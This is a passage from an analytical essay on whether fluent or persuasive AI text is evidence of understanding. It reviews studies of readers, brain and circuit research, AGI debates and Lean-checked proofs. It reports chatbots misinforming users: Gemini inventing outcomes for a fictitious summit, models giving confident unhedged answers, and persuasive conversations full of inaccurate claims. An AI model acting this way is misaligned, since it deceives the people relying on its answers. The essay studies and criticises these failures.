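A style can also belong to a particular person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two partners and tried to pick out the real person. They chose the system over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. In an earlier part of the study with only human players, people said they had relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts, all of which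 the system was built to reproduce.

### Do readers notice errors?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a cough already knows it's a machine. They need to judge whether the answer is right, which is a different task from telling whether a human or a machine wrote it.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied this task closely but on a very small scale. Three researchers on the team assessed answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them. They worked in three rounds of ten, seven and six questions, and the last round included questions about things that did not exist.

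Gemini, for example, confirmed that a fictitious "AI & Democracy Summit" had taken place in Brussels in April 2025 and listed its outcomes. It cited credible documents on related topics, but none was about the summit. When asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes to it. None of the three evaluators objected.

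The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, and seldom complained about irrelevant material. Gemini answered a question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words and Le Chat in 386, but the longer answer did not give better information. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. For one answer about a travel schedule, one evaluator gave the lowest possible relevance score, another gave a middling score and the third gave the highest.

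In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, attentive, well-educated readers whose job was to assess answers sometimes let clear mistakes through. The researchers conclude that people become worse at recognising errors as answers become more fluent and plausible, but the study can't establish this because they neither varied nor measured fluency. The questions and scoring forms also changed from round to round, and three people are too few to show how readers in general behave.

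Presentation also affected readers' trust in more controlled work. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025, as summarised by Oliveira and colleagues, that phrases such as "I am sure" significantly raised people's trust in a model's answers. Longer answers also raised trust, even when they were no more accurate. Readers have some reason to take length as a sign of care, since a person who writes at length has usually spent time on the subject, but a model can add three paragraphs in a few seconds.

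The 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders suggests that errors in newer models' writing are no easier to spot. People in the contest also missed false claims made by humans, so machine prose can't be the only reason readers miss errors. Checking takes time, and a reader in a hurry is in much the same position as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading test.

### What makes readers more careful

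Readers can discount how easy or hard a text is to read when they see the cause. Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer that was low on toner, so readers could see why the text was faint and streaky. They overcorrected and rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for a clean copy, though only 27 students took part.

If polish works the same way, readers who remember that a chatbot writes smoothly about everything should give the smoothness less weight. They might even overcorrect and distrust a good answer because it sounds like AI. The interrogators in the Turing test had already stopped treating good prose as a sign of a human. But Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators still treated length and references as signs of a good answer, even though they knew they were reading chatbots.

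Warnings help in some experiments. The advantage of rhyming sayings shrank when McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cautioned people to separate what a saying claimed from how it was worded. Ye and colleagues list several measures that have reduced the effect of repetition: telling people about the effect, warning them beforehand that some statements may be false, and asking them to rate each statement's accuracy when they first read it. The first reading seems to matter a good deal. The reader's task at that point, the time available and any cues about truth all help explain why some studies find larger effects than others. Orchinik and Rand also found that a general warning gave people some protection against political persuasion by an AI.

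The wording of a label also matters. According to Ye and colleagues, labelling a claim as disputed by fact-checkers barely weakened the effect of repetition, while labelling it "false" eliminated the effect. A notice that an AI wrote a text is vaguer than either label, because it doesn't identify which statements to doubt. It might still change how someone reads the whole text, as Descartes's name did for the students.

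Readers may also forget the source of a claim before they forget the claim. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1992 experiment in which people heard statements in a man's voice and a woman's voice and learned that one of the speakers always made false statements. Later they judged that speaker's statements truer than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements still felt familiar. A parent who reads that a cough without a fever is nothing to worry about could likewise remember the advice after forgetting that it came from a chatbot.

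Expressions of uncertainty avoid part of this problem because they mark particular statements. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong, and hedges 30 of its answers, including 15 of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only the hedged answers will catch 15 errors, while one who checks 30 answers at random will catch six on average.

That benefit depends on where the hedges fall. The performed hesitancy that Bakhshi counted doesn't show a reader which claims to check. Training on reward models that favour direct answers, like the ones Fein and colleagues tested, would also discourage models from expressing doubt where a reader most needs to see it.

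## Is fluency or persuasiveness evidence of understanding or intelligence?

A fluent answer is evidence of understanding if a system that did not understand the subject would have been unlikely to write it. When only people wrote fluent answers, readers could usually assume this was so. Whether they can still assume it depends partly on how closely language and thought are connected.

### Language and thought in the brain

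Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from the human brain. When people in a scanner read or listen to sentences, a group of areas called the language network, mostly in the left hemisphere, becomes active. This network does not respond when people do arithmetic, read computer code or work out what someone else believes. Logic problems engage a different network even when they are presented in words.

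Brain damage can also remove either ability and leave much of the other. People with global aphasia have almost no language but can still reason. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can still speak fluently but lose much of their knowledge of the world. They may have trouble recalling that pumpkins are usually orange, even when looking at pictures.

Mahowald and colleagues describe a similar gap in early language models. Some could correctly use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", yet had trouble working out that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be too. The researchers also warn against the reverse mistake of dismissing a model's command of grammar because it is bad at arithmetic.

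Some neuroscientists dispute this account of the brain. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite critics who think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who question the division between formal and functional language use altogether. A model may also be organised differently from a brain, so Hanna and colleagues looked for the division inside five open base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

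### The same division inside models

Hanna and colleagues searched each model for circuits, which are small sets of internal connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. To find the circuit for verb agreement, they compared a model's activity on phrases like "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and estimated how much each connection contributed to choosing "are" over "is". They kept just enough of the most important connections to recover 85% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried activity from the other phrase.

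Five of the tasks were formal, such as giving the plural of an invented word (one "trult", two "trults"). Five were functional, such as remembering which box holds an apple or naming the capital of France.

The researchers compared the circuits in two ways. The first was overlap, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 20 in common have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The second was how well one task's circuit performs a different task, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model and 0 means it contributes nothing.

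| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median performance on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The circuits for formal language tasks overlapped little, even with each other, so by this measure the models had no single language area like the one in the brain. The second measure, how well a circuit for one task performs another, gives some support for a division between formal and functional tasks. Circuits for one formal task could perform other formal tasks a little, but could perform functional tasks almost not at all. This pattern was clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with individual neurons.

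In these models, then, the circuits that make a verb agree with its subject are mostly separate from those that recall a capital city, and good grammar doesn't guarantee good recall. But the models could do both. The researchers had chosen tasks that the models performed well, and left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it. Separate circuits are a reason to test the two abilities separately, but they aren't evidence that the models lack either.

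### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more fundamental reason for doubt in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text receives only the words, so they argue that it cannot learn this relation.

They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It has never seen the things they write about, but it learns the patterns in their messages well enough to answer in one person's place after cutting the cable. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has no useful reply.

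However, Mahowald and colleagues point out that patterns of words contain both facts and common sense, and they accept that a model could learn much of functional competence from language. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell reports a stronger claim by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that predicting text well requires understanding the world it describes. Many current models also learn from images, so "form alone" no longer describes their training.

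The bear story contains a prediction about behaviour, and chatbots now routinely answer practical questions of that kind. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is harder to refute, because if meaning requires a link to the world that text cannot supply, no answer, however useful, could show that a model trained on text had grasped it.

### Plausible answers and indifference to truth

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for when "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A search engine returns several documents that readers have to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer, so readers can feel they know something without having judged any evidence.

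They argue that the model has not judged any evidence either. They describe generating text as a walk on a graph, where each step leads to another token with a learned probability. Nothing in the walk distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, which makes its text more fluent but gives it no new way to check facts.

This description is correct, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. After "17 × 24 =", a model might make "408" likely because it has seen that calculation before, or because it has multiplied the numbers. The graph looks the same in both cases. Developers also train models on problems where a program checks the answers, so the probabilities depend partly on whether answers are correct. The point about readers holds either way, because a parent who accepts an answer about a cough without checking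 it has not evaluated it.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to language models, as Véliz had done with chatbots. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. DeVilling's example is a model that tells a customer to expect a parcel in three to five business days without access to any delivery records. He blames RLHF, because raters tend to prefer a complete, confident answer to an admission of ignorance. He defines an assertion as bullshit when its force depends on the impression it makes instead of the evidence for it, so a system can produce bullshit without intending anything.

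He also explains why a model can have a good internal estimate of its own reliability and still mislead people. Suppose it is 70% confident in each of 50 answers, and 35 turn out to be right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers without expressing any doubt, readers who believe them will be wrong 15 times.

DeVilling argues from examples and other people's findings, and he overstates his case when he writes that truth has no influence on the reward, because raters mark down errors they notice. His account also concerns what training rewards, which is different from what the system knows. A chemist who writes advertisements for face cream may not care whether the copy is true, but she still understands chemistry. If models do produce bullshit, their wording is poor evidence of understanding, but they may still understand a good deal.

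### How much a fluent answer should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this more precise:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the system understands) / P(evidence if it does not)

Suppose someone starts with even odds, or 50%, that a system understands a subject. The probabilities below are invented.

| Evidence | Probability with understanding | Probability without | New belief |
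|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent answer from a current model | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Fluent answer, when programs rarely wrote one | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| Solution to a new, hard problem | 60% | 1% | 98% |

In the first row, the odds rise from 1 to 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, which is a probability of 51%. The same answer from an early program would have been strong evidence of understanding, because a program without understanding could almost never have written it then. Solving the hard problem is the strongest evidence of the three, even though a system with understanding fails it 40% of the time.

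A fluent answer is weak evidence for understanding, not evidence against it, because it still raises the probability of understanding slightly, from 50% to 51%. Someone who was 95% confident because they assumed only an intelligent system could write so well should drop to 51%, not to zero, when they learn that the assumption is false. To go lower, they would need evidence that is more likely without understanding than with it. With the numbers in the first row, a garbled answer has a 1% chance with understanding and a 5% chance without, so it would lower the probability to 17%.

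Additional fluent answers don't raise the belief much either, because training on an enormous amount of text explains all of them. Ten answers would raise it to about 60% if they were independent pieces of evidence, but a reader who has seen one has learned most of what the other nine could show.

People can also agree on every observation and still disagree about the conclusion. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives an example about consciousness, which is a separate question from understanding. One optimistic reading of the evidence about language models gives a probability of 0.793 that they are conscious. The probability falls to 0.099 if the assessor keeps that reading and changes only which levels of description are likely to matter for consciousness. Someone who believes that understanding requires conscious experience may similarly think that a model is equally likely to solve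 a problem with or without that experience, in which case no number of solved problems will change their mind.

### The argument from broad performance

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that language models already have general intelligence, meaning that they can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. People judge one another's intelligence from what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They think that no single test is decisive but that the evidence accumulates.

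An article by Erika Johnson for the University of California describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because few people could achieve it. They judged that the best models had already reached the first two levels.

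This argument is an inference to the best explanation. If only general intelligence would make success on so many different tasks likely, then the successes are strong evidence of it. Conversational success adds little evidence, since GPT-4.5's success rate in the Turing test doubled when it adopted the manner of a shy teenager. Expert performance is much harder to explain by style.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that anyone inferring intelligence from a system's responses has to consider how the system came about. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she should look more carefully if she knows that many people have worked hard to make imitation fruit and that some of it may be in the shop. Engineers have likewise worked hard to make language models respond as people do, so good responses are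 weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a model than when they come from a person.

Maudlin also imagines a huge table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. It could hold a conversation, but no one would call it intelligent. The example proves that behaviour alone cannot define intelligence, but a table does not seriously explain how real models work. A table covering every 20-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Maudlin accepts that such tables are impractical, but cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

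Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, thinks the comparison with people is unfair for a related reason. Scientists don't fully know how the human mind works, so they can only explain people's behaviour by intelligence. He argues that they do know how language models work, and that statistical prediction of tokens is enough to explain what the models do. He would call a machine generally intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

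This standard seems too strict. Vannacci says that machine intelligence is possible in principle. But any machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so it is hard to see how one could meet the standard. A complete account of the brain's neurons would not show that people understand nothing. "Predicting tokens" also describes the task a model learned, but not how the model performs it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's article that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged".

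In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object mainly to the evidence from benchmarks. Companies have a strong incentive to train models on the tests themselves or on similar material, so high scores are likely even if the ability is narrow. Eryk Salvaggio makes the point more sharply in *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* (Tech Policy Press), arguing that the industry no longer looks for signs of thought and instead "uses language to forge the evidence". In Bayesian terms, training a system to produce a sign of intelligence raises the probability of seeing that sign when the intelligence is absent.

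Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't show they could reason about people. In another study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

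That finding matters to anyone who relies on a model's judgement, but it does not refute Chen and colleagues, who don't think intelligence has to work as it does in people. Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means, so both sides could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expect general intelligence to include persistent goals and reliable performance in unfamiliar settings. Chen and colleagues compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could count as intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) separates what intelligence is from how anyone could tell whether a machine has it.

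### What persuasiveness adds

Persuasiveness seems to be better evidence of understanding than fluency is. To change someone's mind, a speaker may need to know which arguments are relevant to the question and what the listener already believes. A system that persuaded people this way would have to understand something about both the subject and the listener.

The experiments suggest that models can persuade without much of this. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, and information about the listener added less than half a point to its effect. In the *Levers* experiments, the conversations selected as most persuasive had nearly twice the usual share of inaccurate claims. The six models that Pohl and colleagues tested could not predict which comments people would find convincing. These were not the models used in the persuasion experiments,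 but the result suggests that a model can be persuasive without understanding its listener well.

Larger models are generally more persuasive, so persuasiveness may be somewhat correlated with general ability. But a developer can also make a model's replies more persuasive without giving the model any new knowledge. *Levers* used a reward model to choose among a small Llama model's drafts, which made the replies much more persuasive without changing the Llama model itself. The reward model had learned something about what changes people's minds, but its training didn't measure whether the arguments were sound.

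Suppose that 90% of systems that understand a political issue could move opinions by ten points, and that 60% of systems that don't understand it could do the same by writing long messages quickly. If we initially thought a system was 50% likely to understand the issue, seeing it move opinions that far would raise our estimate to 60%. If every system had to write briefly, the success rates might fall to 60% and 30%, and the same result would raise our estimate to 67%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that removing another route to success can make persuasion better evidence of understanding, even if fewer systems then succeed.

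The volume of argument is also some evidence of understanding or intelligence. Producing 37 relevant, checkable claims in a conversation with a stranger requires a large store of information and some ability to select from it. It doesn't require the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which matters most to someone seeking advice.

### Tests that good prose cannot pass

Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Anna should look in the drawer, because she didn't see the move. Mahowald and colleagues recount that one team reported language models had mastered such tasks, but the models did worse than chance when another team added simple controls, such as having someone tell the absent character about the move.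 Anna should then look on the shelf, but a model that had only learned how these stories usually end would still answer "the drawer".

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to current ones, but the method of changing a detail that matters and keeping the rest of the story the same is still useful. A researcher could apply it to persuasion by having a model write a message for each of two people who oppose a policy for different reasons, then randomly giving each person either their own message or the other's. If people's own messages persuaded them more, the model must have used some of the information it had about them. If both messages worked equally well, the model might still understand the two people, but its success in persuading them would not be evidence that it does.

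A similar test could show whether a model grasps an argument. The researcher would invent a town, its by-laws and a dispute, so that the training text could not contain the answer. Each case would have two versions, differing in one fact that reverses the correct decision. A system that ignored that fact would get one version right and the other wrong. A system that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time, and its chance of getting ten pairs right would be less than one in a million. The parent's question about the cough, asked again once the baby is feeding less, is such a pair.

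Existing benchmarks don't always guard against memorised answers. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) cites a 2019 argument by François Chollet, an AI researcher, that developers can make a model skilled at a benchmark by using enough training data. Mitchell adds that tests for people don't account for memorisation on this scale, because their designers could assume that no candidate had memorised much of the internet.

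She also describes researchers at Apple who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from research on robustness and transfer that the evidence doesn't yet support attributing human-like reasoning to these models. It also cites the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, who call current AI systems "decoys" because researchers may mistake success on particular tasks for human-like thought.

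Such failures count less against understanding if a system that did understand would be likely to make them too. Irrelevant details also trip up schoolchildren. A failure that disappears when someone rewords the question shows that an ability is unreliable, but doesn't show that the ability was never there.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Some of the best evidence of what models can do comes from mathematics, where a proof doesn't have to convince a human reader if a computer can check it. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, checks that every step follows from earlier ones and rejects any invalid step, however elegantly the model has described it.

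In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the proof, which was formalized in Lean a day after the models found it. No one had solved the problem before, so the models could not have copied a finished solution from their training text. This result is much closer to the third row of the Bayesian table than to the first.

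Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in their reply to Chen, discounted earlier AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued that the models were mainly searching through and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The second objection doesn't apply to the local smoothing conjecture, which implies other central conjectures that many mathematicians had tried to prove.

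The first objection may still apply, since a computer check shows that a proof is valid, but not how the model found it. But human mathematicians also recombine existing techniques. If a system can do this well enough to solve problems that experts could not, recombination is a weak reason to deny that it understands the mathematics. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience will still deny it, but they would have to accept that a system can do research mathematics without understanding in their sense.

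A checked proof has limits as evidence. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of ability in medicine or politics, because developers can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, and its abilities in other subjects may lag behind. Mitchell calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones in people, but it does so less reliably in models.

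No program can check advice about a baby's cough in the same way, but researchers could record what a model recommends for many children and compare it with what doctors later find. Without asking parents whether the answers sounded right, they could count how many seriously ill children the model recommended taking to a doctor and how many healthy ones it recommended keeping at home.
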